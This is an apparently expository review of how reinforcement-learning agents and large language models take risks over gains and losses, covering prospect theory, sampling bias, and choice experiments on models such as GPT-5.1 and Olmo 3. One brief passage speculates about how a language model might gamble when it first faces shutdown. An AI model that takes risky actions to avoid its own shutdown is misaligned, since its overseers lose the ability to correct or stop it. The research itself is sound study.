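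pα⁺(H − V) = (1 − p)α⁻(V − L), so V = [pα⁺H + (1 − p)α⁻L] / [pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻].

If the learner weights bad surprises twice as heavily as good ones (α⁻ = 2α⁺), then V at even odds is (H + 2L)/3. It values an even chance of winning 100 or nothing at 33, so it prefers a sure gain of 50. It values an even chance of losing 100 or nothing at −67, so it prefers a sure loss of 50. It is therefore risk-averse for both gains and losses and shows no reflection effect. If good surprises count double instead, the values are 67 and −33, and the learner is risk-seeking for both.

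This rule can look like loss aversion. The learner accepts an even chance of losing 100 only if it could otherwise win more than 200, almost exactly what Tversky and Kahneman's median student required. When every outcome is a loss, their loss-aversion factor cancels out, but the learner's asymmetry still affects its choices because it measures surprises against its own estimate. If it expects −67, a payoff of 0 is a positive surprise. An experimenter who offers only gambles that mix gains and losses therefore cannot tell the two apart.

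### A curved response to surprise

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this rule by passing the prediction error through an increasing function u:

V ← V + αu(x − V).

The estimate settles where the average of u(x − V) is zero. Using two learning rates is the special case where u is made of two straight lines. The paper presents curved versions of u as a way to reproduce people's different risk preferences for gains and losses, but whether they do so depends on the odds.

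At even odds they cannot. An even chance of losing 100 is the same as an even chance of winning 100 with 100 subtracted from both outcomes. Subtracting a constant from every payoff lowers the settled estimate by the same constant, whatever the shape of u. If the learner values the chance of winning at 41, it must value the chance of losing at −59, and both values are 9 below the gamble's average payoff.

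A reflection can appear at other odds. One of the paper's curves squares the surprise and gives good surprises half as much weight as bad ones. A learner with this curve values an 80% chance of winning 100 at 59, well below the average of 80, and an 80% chance of losing 100 at −74, slightly better than the average of −80. It therefore avoids risk with likely gains and gambles with likely losses. With 20% chances it does the opposite, valuing the gain at 26 and the loss at −41. This is the full pattern that prospect theory describes for people. It arises because the rarer outcome is also the bigger surprise, and squaring gives big surprises extra influence. When a loss of 100 is 80% likely, the rarer outcome is losing nothing, so the estimate moves towards zero.

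The S-shaped curve of prospect theory's value function produces risk seeking over losses when applied to outcomes, but it can produce risk aversion when applied to surprises, the differences between the rewards a learner receives and those it expected. Shen and colleagues try a curve of this shape that takes the square root of surprises, and they liken its effect to the way prospect theory weights losses. However, their curve shrinks small probabilities of loss, which prospect theory's 1992 formula inflates. The learner values a 20% chance of losing 100 at only −12 and an 80% chance at −97, so it would rather accept a sure loss of 80 than take the 80% gamble.

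A learner needs a fixed zero to show a reflection effect at even odds. Designers can supply one by transforming the reward before the agent learns from it. *An extended reinforcement learning model of basal ganglia* uses another method in a simulation of bees choosing between flowers with steady and variable nectar. The model subtracts a variance term when an option's learned value is positive and adds it when the value is negative. Both methods build the reflection effect in by hand, so neither shows that learning would create it.

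### Bad luck that goes uncorrected

So far, the learner has kept sampling the gamble regardless of its estimated value. An agent that chooses which options to sample stops sampling those with low estimates, which affects what it learns. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study the common ε-greedy method, in which the agent picks the option with the highest average reward so far, except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it picks at random. In their example, a safe lever always gives a reward of 0, and a risky lever gives 1 or −1 with equal probability.

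Suppose the agent chooses a lever at random on 10% of steps (ε = 10%). If its first pull of the risky lever gives a reward of −1, the lever looks worse than the safe one, and the agent tries it again on only 5% of steps. If the first pull gives a reward of 1, the agent keeps pulling, and more typical rewards soon lower its estimate. It therefore corrects overestimates quickly and underestimates slowly.

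By a rough calculation, the bias makes the risky lever look better only about 19% of the time in the long run, although the two levers are equally good. The agent's total winnings from the risky lever average zero, because the lever's payoff averages zero. The agent pulls the lever 19 times as often when the total is positive as when it is negative, so the total moves about √19, or 4.4, times as far from zero when it is positive. For the average to stay at zero, the total must be negative about 4.4 times as often as it is positive.

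Haupt and Narayanan prove that if the exploration rate ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring, the probability of choosing the safe option approaches 1. The proof assumes that the safe option has a fixed payoff and the risky options have symmetric payoffs. In simulations, the bias towards the safe option persisted without symmetry, and it weakened but did not disappear when the safest option's payoff also varied. The bias also lasted a long time when the risky option had a higher average payoff, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, while the safe option always gave 0.

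The prediction is the same for losses, because an ε-greedy agent's behaviour doesn't change if we add a constant to every payoff or multiply every payoff by a positive number. If we multiply the payoffs in the example by 50 and then subtract 50, the agent must choose between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. It still drifts towards the safe lever, so this bias makes an agent accept sure losses that a person would gamble to escape.

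Designers can correct the bias by adding a bonus to options the agent has seldom tried. Haupt and Narayanan show that a large enough bonus makes the agent risk-neutral. Designers can also divide each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that option. This works for two options if the agent explores enough, but it failed in a simulation with three. Dividing by the probability itself removes the bias from the estimates, but the simulated agent then became risk-seeking.

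The bias also depends on what the agent can observe. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (Homma and Takezawa, 2024) cites a 2007 analysis by Denrell, which found that even a risk-neutral learner can appear risk-averse if it learns only from the options it chooses. If it also sees the reward it would have received from the other option, it can correct a low early estimate of the risky option without choosing it again.

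### A reference point from the starting estimate

Homma and Takezawa's own simulations did produce a difference in risk-taking between gains and losses. They evolved populations of 1,000 learners for 5,000 generations, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, selecting those that collected more reward across four tasks. They then gave the evolved learners pairs of options with equal averages, one far more variable than the other. Both options averaged 20 or 10 in the gain tasks, and −10 or −20 in the loss tasks. Between 45% and 55% of the learners chose the variable option more often in the loss tasks, depending on how many of the tasks they evolved on had rewarded risk-taking.

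The starting estimates must account for the difference, because the learning rates alone cannot. Each update depends only on the gap between payoff and estimate, and each choice depends only on the gap between the two estimates, so lowering all the payoffs and starting estimates by 40 would leave the behaviour unchanged. The task averaging −20 is the task averaging 20 with every payoff lowered by 40, but the learners start both tasks with estimates of 0.

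In a gain task, the option the learner tries first soon looks better than the untried one, whose estimate is still 0. The learner can then settle on the safer option without trying the other enough to judge it. In a loss task, any option it tries looks worse than an untried one, so it keeps switching and samples both. The starting estimate acts as a reference point, although nobody designed it as one. If it were 20 below the average payoff in both tasks, the learners would behave identically in them.

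Sampling can also matter more than how the learner weights surprises. When at least one of the evolutionary tasks rewarded risk-taking, learners evolved to weight good surprises more than bad ones on average. With unlimited sampling, such learners would be risk-seeking over both gains and losses, but in the gain tasks the largest group almost always chose the safer option. A version with a single learning rate gave the same general pattern.

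### Learning to gamble near ruin

The Q-learning agent in Chen's ruin model started without knowing the odds and learned to play safe in growth and gamble in decline, as the optimal agent does. It kept a table with an estimated return for every action in every position. Chen trained it for 500,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, each ending early if the agent reached ruin. The learned values correlated with the optimal ones at 0.98 in the growth example and 1.00 in the decline example.

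The training conditions favoured this result. The agent acted at random half the time, started each episode from a random position and began with optimistic estimates, so it tried both actions many times near ruin. Haupt and Narayanan's results suggest that an agent that explored less and started without optimistic estimates might learn to avoid the gamble. The correlations are also a loose test because they compare values rather than choices. With a penalty of 100,000 for ruin, any table that captures how the penalty fades with distance from ruin will correlate almost perfectly with the optimal one. Chen treats the experiment as a qualitative reproduction of the theory.

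In this case, learning added nothing to the agent's risk attitude. The agent had enough experience to find the policy with the highest expected return.

### Training with a chosen risk attitude

Designers can also replace expected return with an objective that includes a risk attitude. A long-established choice is exponential utility, the function behind constant absolute risk aversion. With β = −a, the agent is risk-averse when β is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive. For normally distributed payoffs, the certainty equivalent is the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

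*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) introduced a learning rule that estimates this certainty equivalent. The rule multiplies each surprise by a weight that changes smoothly with the surprise's size and sign. Its estimate settles on the exact value only for bell-curve payoffs, but it can come close for others. For an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, with a = 0.01, the rule settles at about −63, and the exact certainty equivalent is −62.

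They used the rule to train five deep reinforcement-learning agents with memory, at β = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In each episode, an agent chose 20 times between an arm with a fixed payoff and an arm with variable payoffs. The payoffs changed between episodes, so the agent had to learn how to learn about a new pair of arms. The variable arm had a variance of 0.5, so an agent with β = −1 should accept a fixed payoff up to 0.25 below that arm's average. As intended, the agents' choices on the last round mostly shifted from cautious to risk-seeking as β rose. But the two cautious agents chose almost at random over a large range of payoffs, which the researchers could not clearly explain.

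The agent with β = 0 should have been risk-neutral but was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues believe the random exploration used in training caused this. The sampling bias may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. With only 20 rounds, even a perfect learner would sometimes give up on the variable arm after a few poor payoffs, because testing it further would reduce its reward. Some of the arms it abandoned would have been as good as the fixed one, so the learner would look risk-averse on the last round.

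In a second test, agents crossed a windy grid to collect a reward of 1, losing 1 for every step spent in water. The most cautious agent took the longest route and sometimes failed to reach the reward in time, while the most risk-seeking agent took the shortest route, beside the water. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return.

A different objective, conditional value at risk, averages only a chosen share of the worst outcomes. An agent that averages the worst 80% values a 50% chance of losing 100 at −62.5, because the loss makes up five eighths of the outcomes it counts.

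For each rule, the table gives the certain outcome that the rule ranks equal to the gamble. The "squared surprises" row uses Shen and colleagues' first curve.

| Rule | 50% chance of winning 100 | 50% chance of losing 100 | 80% chance of winning 100 | 80% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 50 | −50 | 80 | −80 |
| Bad surprises count double | 33 | −67 | 67 | −89 |
| Squared surprises | 41 | −59 | 59 | −74 |
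| Exponential utility, a = 0.01 | 38 | −62 | 70 | −86 |
| Average of the worst 80% | 37.5 | −62.5 | 75 | −100 |
| Prospect theory | 37 | −41 | 57 | −63 |

In every row except the last, the values of the two even gambles differ by 100, because adding a constant to every outcome changes these rules' values by the same constant. Prospect theory does not behave this way because its reference point is fixed, and it is the only rule in the table with a reflection effect at even odds.

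### Agents trained on prospect theory

Several groups have trained agents to maximise value as prospect theory defines it, instead of expected return. In the blog post *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, Velez (2026) compared such an agent with an ordinary one trained by REINFORCE, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. Both had to cross a grid beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushed them towards the edge. Paths close to the cliff were shorter but riskier.

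In the experiment closest to a sure loss, agents on a seven-by-seven grid earned 100 points for reaching the goal and 3 for falling. The ordinary agent always took the safer path. The prospect-theory agent took the risky path 28% of the time, because Velez had set its reference point near the risky path's best possible return. The safe path's reliable reward therefore counted as a loss, and only the risky path offered a chance of breaking even. Both agents had the same rewards, so the gambling here came from a risk attitude. Velez chose the reference point by hand, so the result shows how an agent with a high reference point behaves, but not that ordinary training produces one.

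In another experiment every outcome was a loss, with a cost of 1 per step and 30 for a fall. This time the prospect-theory agent was more cautious than the ordinary agent, which favoured a middle path. It took the safest path 58% of the time without loss aversion and 79% with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25. Prospect theory predicts caution when there is a small chance of a large loss. The jump from 58% to 79% is harder to explain, because the loss-aversion factor should cancel out when all outcomes are losses. Unless the reference point was below zero, the factor only makes the numbers used in training 2.25 times larger. That strengthens the updates, so the agent may have settled more firmly on the path it already preferred.

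*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) reports larger differences. Its agents crossed a grid with four obstacles that carried penalties of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per visit, compared with 1 for an ordinary square, and about one move in ten did not go as intended. Averaged over 100 runs, a Q-learning agent visited the obstacle with the smallest penalty 29.8 times per run, while two prospect-theory agents visited it 0.01 and 1.9 times. None of the three ever visited the obstacle with the largest penalty.

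The paper concludes that the prospect-theory agents behave more like people, but it includes no human participants. The comparison with Q-learning is also doubtful, because the prospect-theory agents had lower total costs in most runs even though Q-learning is supposed to minimise the expected discounted cost. An agent that enters the same costly obstacle 30 times on its way to a goal has probably not learned the task well, so the gap may reflect poor training more than risk attitude. Because every outcome was a cost, the experiment could not compare gains with losses.

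Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, applied the same idea to a deep network by training it normally and then retraining its top layers on the prospect-theory objective. The network steered a simulated robot through a crowd, and an episode ended if the robot hit someone. The retrained agent moved more deliberately and got further before a collision.

### From small agents to large models

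Recent work leaves a gap between these agents and large models. The 2025 and 2026 studies that derive risk-taking from ordinary rewards use optimal policies and, in Chen's case, a table of learned values. Chen leaves deep reinforcement learning to future work. A table stores a separate estimate for each position, but a neural network has to generalise from positions it has seen to those it hasn't. It may do so badly near ruin if it rarely got there in training.

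A small agent typically learns a gamble's odds by trying it many times, but a large language model often reads them in a description and chooses once. A model that has never tried an option cannot abandon it after bad luck, so the sampling bias could affect such a choice only through habits formed in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) tested small agents in one experiment where they could see the contents of the urns they chose between, and in another where they saw only the marbles they drew. In the first, agents trained with β = −1 mostly chose the urn with a certain payoff. Training can therefore give an agent a risk attitude that it applies to described odds, at least when it has trained on descriptions of the same kind.

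A small agent also starts with no information about how people behave. A language model is trained on text about gamblers, bankruptcies and desperate last attempts before it receives any reward, so if it gambles to escape a loss, it may be imitating people. Experiments on small agents cannot measure that influence or show what a language model will do when it first faces shutdown. Chen's agent could reach ruin in each of its 500,000 training episodes, while a large model may never have encountered a shutdown that affected its reward.

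## Choice experiments on language models: measuring attitudes to gains and losses

Researchers can ask a language model the same questions about gambles that psychologists ask people, because both the odds and the choice can be written as text. The answers are easy to collect, and some experiments gather more than ten thousand of them. They are harder to interpret, because a model that gambles to avoid a loss may have a risk attitude or may be repeating a textbook example of one.

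### From answers to a certainty equivalent

Suppose an experimenter offers a model an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, with a sure loss as the alternative. The sure loss rises from 10 to 70, and the experimenter asks about each amount 20 times in new conversations, listing each option first half the time. These counts are invented for illustration:

| Sure loss on offer | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
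|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model gambled, out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 20 |

The model switches at around 40. To attach an uncertainty to that figure, the experimenter can fit a logistic curve for the probability of gambling,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − c))),

where s is the sure loss on offer, c is the sure loss at which both choices are equally likely, and k is how sharply the answers change around that point. The best fit has c = 40 and k = 0.1525. Because the counts are symmetrical around 40, the standard error of c has a simple form,

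1 / (k √(Σ n·p(1 − p))),

where n is the 20 answers per amount, p is the fitted probability of gambling at that amount, and the sum runs over the seven amounts. The sum is 13.0, so the standard error is 1.8 and the 95% interval for c runs from 36.4 to 43.6. The gamble's average is a loss of 50, so this model is risk-seeking over losses.

A second list with all the signs reversed measures the certainty equivalent of an even chance of winning 100. If that were 38, the model would be risk-averse over gains and would show a reflection effect. Its two certainty equivalents would be 78 apart, whereas they are always 100 apart under a rule whose choices don't change when the same constant is added to every outcome.

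The interval covers only the variation between repeated answers to the same questions, and rewording a question might move the estimate much further. Repeating the questions also stops helping when a model always gives the same answer. If this model had accepted every sure loss up to 40 and gambled every time from 50 upwards, its certainty equivalent would lie between 40 and 50, and narrowing that range would require testing amounts in between.

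An experimenter can also ask for the certainty equivalent directly. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model $100 in capital and asks for the most it would pay to enter a gamble. This takes one question instead of 140. But the model may just calculate the gamble's average payoff or repeat a number from the prompt, and the price it names may not match the choices it would make.

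### Reflection, loss aversion and wording

A test of the reflection effect compares gain-only gambles with loss-only gambles, while a test of loss aversion needs gambles that combine possible gains and losses. If a curve is fitted only to choices among losses, a large loss-aversion factor can't be distinguished from very consistent answers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) avoids this problem by dropping the factor and fitting separate values of k for gains and losses.

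Some tests of loss aversion measure something else. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) offers a model a choice between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with even chances of losing *a* or winning more than 2*a*. A model that keeps choosing the sure gain counts as loss-averse. But ordinary risk aversion would produce the same answers, and so would risk neutrality if the possible win is less than 3*a*. With *a* = 10 and a possible win of 25, the gamble averages 7.5, so a risk-neutral model should take the sure 10.

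An experimenter can test sensitivity to wording by changing only the description of the outcomes and keeping the outcomes fixed. For example, "200 of 600 people are saved" and "400 of 600 people die" describe the same result. Reversing the signs, so that gains become losses and losses become gains, changes the outcomes themselves, although researchers often call both methods "framing".

The distinction affects how to read Ge and colleagues' results. One of their problems is a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, posed first as gains and then as losses. The gamble averages 4,000, so a risk-neutral agent gambles on the gain and accepts the sure loss. Under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, the chance of winning is worth about 2,840 and the chance of losing about −3,170, so an agent takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss.

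Ge and colleagues' measure of frame consistency gives the highest score to an agent that switches options when the signs change. A risk-neutral agent and an agent with a perfect reflection effect both switch, so they score the same. This may explain why gain and loss frames influenced people much less than they influenced many of the models, which Ge and colleagues call surprising. How closely a model's choices match those of a risk-neutral agent is a better guide to the reflection effect.

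### What can distort the answers

Ge and colleagues divide their models into reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems, and conversational models. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. Because the fitted curve has no term for order, a model that tends to pick whichever option comes first can appear to choose at random.

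Arithmetic errors can look like risk attitudes too. Another of Ge and colleagues' problems compares a 33% chance of 100 with a 34% chance of 96, with expected values of 33 and 32.64. A model that estimates roughly can easily choose the option with the lower expected value. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reduces this confusion by giving models a competency test first and fitting curves only for those that pass.

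Models may also recognise well-known problems. One of the four scenarios in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) closely resembles a disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman made famous. When GPT-4.1 could read extra information before choosing, it picked the safe option in 73% of runs of the version of that scenario that mentioned 400 certain deaths, and in at least 96.7% of runs of every other scenario. The familiar problem may have triggered a remembered pattern, or the mention of deaths may itself have affected the model's choices.

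Editing a familiar problem can help distinguish these explanations. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tried this with Jev, an AI decision model. In the original scenario, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 answers under gain wording. Under loss wording, it chose the risky option in 15 of 250 answers when that option came first and in none when it came second. In the edited scenario, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 answers, but loss wording lowered the probability it returned for the risky option by about 11 percentage points on average, the opposite of the human pattern.

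In most of these experiments nothing is at stake, and the prompt often reveals that the model is taking part in a study. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, for example, Marks and Vollberg (2026) told their models that they were participants in a decision-making study. A model's training text contains descriptions of how people behave in such studies and advice to choose the option with the best average outcome, and the prompt could lead the model to draw on either. To check for this, an experimenter could place the same choice inside an ordinary task and see whether the answer changes.

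A model may also misjudge the odds when a scenario describes them in words. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates perceived risk from attitude by relating a model's decisions to the level of risk it perceives. One number measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived risk, and another measures the bias in the pattern of decisions. Two models that gamble equally often can therefore get different results if one perceives less risk in the gamble.

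### How far wording moves the choice

Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six models that answered without reasoning first. Each scenario put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option kept a third of them, and the risky option kept all or none. Two scenarios gave the risky option a 1 in 3 chance of success, so both options kept the same amount on average. The other two gave a range of 10% to 50%. Every scenario appeared in both gain and loss wording. In some runs, the model could open as many as four cards with more information about the options before choosing.

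| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points, no cards | Gap in points, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

The percentages without cards come from 120 runs per wording. All six models shifted in the direction that prospect theory predicts, as if the wording had set their reference point. But in the scenarios with a 1-in-3 chance, a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option, so even a faint association between loss words and gambling could decide every answer. The gap therefore shows how often the wording changes the choice, but not how strong its influence is. An experimenter could measure that strength by reducing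 the sure loss from 400 to 350, 300 and so on until the model stopped gambling.

Reading the cards reduced the gap for most models, though not necessarily because the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details count against the gamble, and the models nearly always opened the card about the worst case. A model that leaned towards gambling under loss wording therefore read mostly reasons not to gamble. The prompt format also changed when cards were available. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, with a gap of 36 points after two cards and 66 after four.

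Exact phrasing also had a large effect. Across the original scenarios and two paraphrases of each, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The many runs don't make up for having only four scenarios, because most runs repeat the same few questions. Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models, citing Ge and colleagues' finding that these are largely insensitive to framing. That finding comes from problems with reversed signs, so a reasoning model might still respond to a change of wording alone.

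Changing the wording has less predictable effects in longer tasks. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared the effect of gain and loss wording on advice in high-stakes situations with the ordinary variation between repeated answers. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, the wording changed the kind of recommendation in about a third of matched sets across seven models. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals. In simulated auctions, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that loss wording made models underbid more, moving the average measure of underbidding from −2.67 to −3.44. The paper notes that a simple application of loss aversion would predict the opposite.

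### Choices between amounts of money

Marks and Vollberg tested nine models on even-odds gambles with stakes from £0.20 to £12. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants, which are separate sets of runs, and each participant made 90 choices. A third of the gambles involved only gains, a third only losses and a third both.

Five of the nine models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano, nearly always chose the option with the better average. They took the gamble on 94% to nearly 100% of the questions where it had the better average, and on 10% or fewer of those where it had the worse one. Since a third of the questions involved only losses, these models are unlikely to have a reflection effect as large as the one seen in people. When the averages were equal, most of the nine models usually took the sure option.

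The pooled rates don't rule out a reflection effect in a less predictable model such as Llama 4 Maverick, which gambled on 32% of questions where the gamble had the better average outcome and 23% where it had the worse one. A model that gambled on every question about losses and on no others would gamble about a third of the time overall. Prospect theory should describe such a model well, but none of Marks and Vollberg's fits worked for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick also gambled in 95% of Chandramouli and Gernand's runs under loss wording, so a strong response to loss wording may not carry over to plain sums of money.

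Loss aversion was weak. Across the nine models, Marks and Vollberg's estimates of the loss-aversion factor ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 for Tversky and Kahneman's students. They also tested two models on a version about buying stocks, but the models followed the average payoffs almost perfectly in most conditions, which made the factor impossible to estimate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found a factor of about 1 in the reasoning versions of Qwen3 under neutral conditions.

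A model's ratings of its feelings about money are a poor guide to its choices. When Marks and Vollberg asked for one rating at a time, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down. GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated all the amounts together, and those ratings were almost proportional to the money. GPT-5-nano often rated a win of £12 as 12 and a loss of £12 as −12. The separate ratings show a strong gain–loss asymmetry that largely disappears when the models choose.

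Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and 360 people on three basic problems, each with gains and with losses. They asked the models every question ten times in each condition. The choices of the three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral agent. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. A strong reflection effect would have pushed the reasoning models towards the opposite choice on the problem with a sure loss of 3,500, but no other problem included a sure loss.

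Ge and colleagues also presented the same gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reading these lists is closer to how a small agent learns, but without the agent's sampling bias. The conversational models moved much further from risk neutrality when they read the lists instead of stated odds. The leading reasoning models changed less, though Gemini 2.5 Pro changed noticeably.

Fitted parameters can look more precise than they are. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, Ge and colleagues' best fit raises amounts of money to the power 0.87, which on its own would produce risk aversion over gains and risk seeking over losses. Their 95% interval for this exponent, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes the best estimate and implies the reverse pattern. Exponents of 0.87 and 1.33 both predict the risk-neutral choice in all six problems when each is paired with a suitable weighting of probabilities. GPT-5.1's choices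 are therefore compatible with either exponent, so neither is good evidence of a risk attitude.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that prospect theory described larger models better than smaller ones, but that estimates of loss aversion were unstable. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the estimates reached the limit of the allowed range, which suggests that the models' choices were irregular. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models on scenarios with equal averages and found that their willingness to take risks depended on the kind of gains and losses described. It also presented the choice as a bare mathematical expression to separate the effect of the language from that of the numbers.

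*LLM economicus?* estimated certainty equivalents for gains, losses and mixed gambles, with 100 answers per setting. GPT-4 was risk-averse over losses, so it would have accepted some sure losses that most people would gamble to avoid. The 2024 result and newer ones give little support to a general reflection effect in choices about money.

### Models that chase losses

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) examined how six models reacted to their own losses by having them play a slot machine repeatedly and searching their written responses for loss-chasing language. In some responses after a loss, the model made recovering its original stake the new goal and used that goal to justify a much larger bet. Such language was more common in five of the six models when they could choose the size of their bets. Among decisions made right after a loss, the increase was between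 4.8 and 17.7 percentage points.

Prompts that gave the model a goal also increased loss-chasing language, in all six models when counted per game and in four when counted only after losses. The goal can explain this even if the models have no preference for risk. A model that must reach a certain balance has to take bigger gambles once it falls behind, just as an agent that needs 10 points to pass gambles when the safe move would leave it at 8. The increase with variable betting is harder to explain this way, but words about recovering losses are weaker evidence than the bets themselves.

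A stronger test would compare two games in which the model has the same balance, rounds left and instructions, but reached that balance by losing in one game and winning in the other. The instructions must state the machine's odds, so that the model has nothing to learn from its past results. If the model still bets more after losing, its choices depend on a reference point.

### The same model before and after training

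Developers usually train an assistant in several stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which predicts the next word. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training makes it favour the answers that people or other models ranked higher. Some models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks their answers and rewards the correct ones. If a model's attitude to losses comes from human text, it should already be present in the base model, whereas if it comes from reward training, it should appear or change in the later stages.

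Ge and colleagues came closest to tracking these stages. They tested Olmo 3, an open family of models, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In the table, the exponent is the power to which the fitted curve raises amounts of money. Consistency over losses is the curve's k for losses, which can be at most 1,000.

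| Version | Stage | Exponent, stated odds | Exponent, histories | Consistency over losses, stated odds | Consistency over losses, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | Supervised | 0.88 | 2.40 | 130 | 0.01 |
| 7B Instruct | Preference | 0.88 | 1.50 | 142 | 0.07 |
| 7B Instruct | Reinforcement | 0.88 | 1.25 | 121 | 1.29 |
| 7B Think | Supervised | 1.27 | 0.78 | 509 | 10.6 |
| 7B Think | Preference | 1.33 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 824 |
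| 7B Think | Reinforcement | 1.33 | 0.73 | 1,000 | 466 |
| 32B Think | Supervised | 1.33 | 0.88 | 1,000 | 355 |
| 32B Think | Preference | 1.33 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 563 |
| 32B Think | Reinforcement | 1.33 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 235 |

When the odds were stated, the later training stages barely changed the curves. Ge and colleagues conclude that neither preference training nor reinforcement learning had a systematic effect, and they suggest that supervised fine-tuning mainly explains the difference between reasoning and conversational models. The training history of 7B Instruct supports this suggestion. Its developers started from the supervised version of 7B Think and applied further supervised training, which uses no reward signal. After that training, the correlation between the fitted curve and the model's choices fell from 1.00 to 0.80, which means the choices became much less regular.

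The effects of training history are less clear. In all three versions, preference training made choices over losses more consistent and moved the exponent closer to 1. This could be a real effect, but some of the intervals are very wide, such as 1.45 to 54.5 for the supervised Instruct model's exponent. Reinforcement learning then lowered consistency over losses in both Think models and raised it in the Instruct model. These results give no evidence that reward training taught the models to gamble to avoid losses.

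Ge and colleagues also compared conversational and reasoning versions of Qwen models. For Qwen3-30B with stated odds, consistency over losses was at its minimum of 0.01 in the Instruct version and at its maximum of 1,000 in the Thinking version. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward, because the versions also differ in their supervised examples. Reasoning models may choose the better average because they have learned to treat such questions as maths problems. Their answers would then reflect skill at calculation, and they might rank outcomes differently when no calculation seems necessary. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation did not make them risk-neutral, and most came closer to risk neutrality when asked for a one-sentence explanation instead.

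Ge and colleagues tested no base models (models that have only been pretrained), but Wang, Li and Chen (2025) did in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices between lotteries and checked how well the best one predicted further choices. Accuracy rose from 70% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 94% for the instruction-tuned version, and from 75% to 83% for Qwen2.5-7B. Instruction tuning therefore made choices more regular, but the paper's sample lottery includes only winnings, so the result can't show whether attitudes to losses changed.

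On a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk, instruction tuning slightly lowered the models' tolerance for risk, from 27.8 to 25.6 for Llama and from 26.9 to 22.7 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues also tested a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose lottery choices were the hardest to predict, with 60% accuracy. DeepSeek made that model by supervised training on the answers of its larger model R1, without reinforcement learning, so its results can't be used to isolate the effect of reward. The developers of both Llama and Qwen combined supervised examples with preference training during instruction tuning, so the effects of the two can't be separated either.

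Two comparisons suggest that pretraining plays a large part in these attitudes, although neither measured attitudes to sure losses. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with different patterns of cognitive bias on each other's instruction data. The resulting biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data, and random variation between training runs had a small effect. Marks and Vollberg found that the base model Llama-3.1-405B rated gains more intensely than losses, so this pattern doesn't require later training, although they tested the base model with an earlier version of the prompt.

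Later training can still change how much risk a model takes. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compared a base model with versions trained to be harmless, helpful and honest. The trained versions put less money into risky assets, and the most strongly trained version invested the least even when the prompt told it to be risk-loving. The shift towards caution was greater in recessions, the opposite of what we would expect if bad times made the models more likely to gamble. But investing during a recession is not a choice between a sure loss and a gamble, and a model that has learned to give responsible financial advice might behave the same way.

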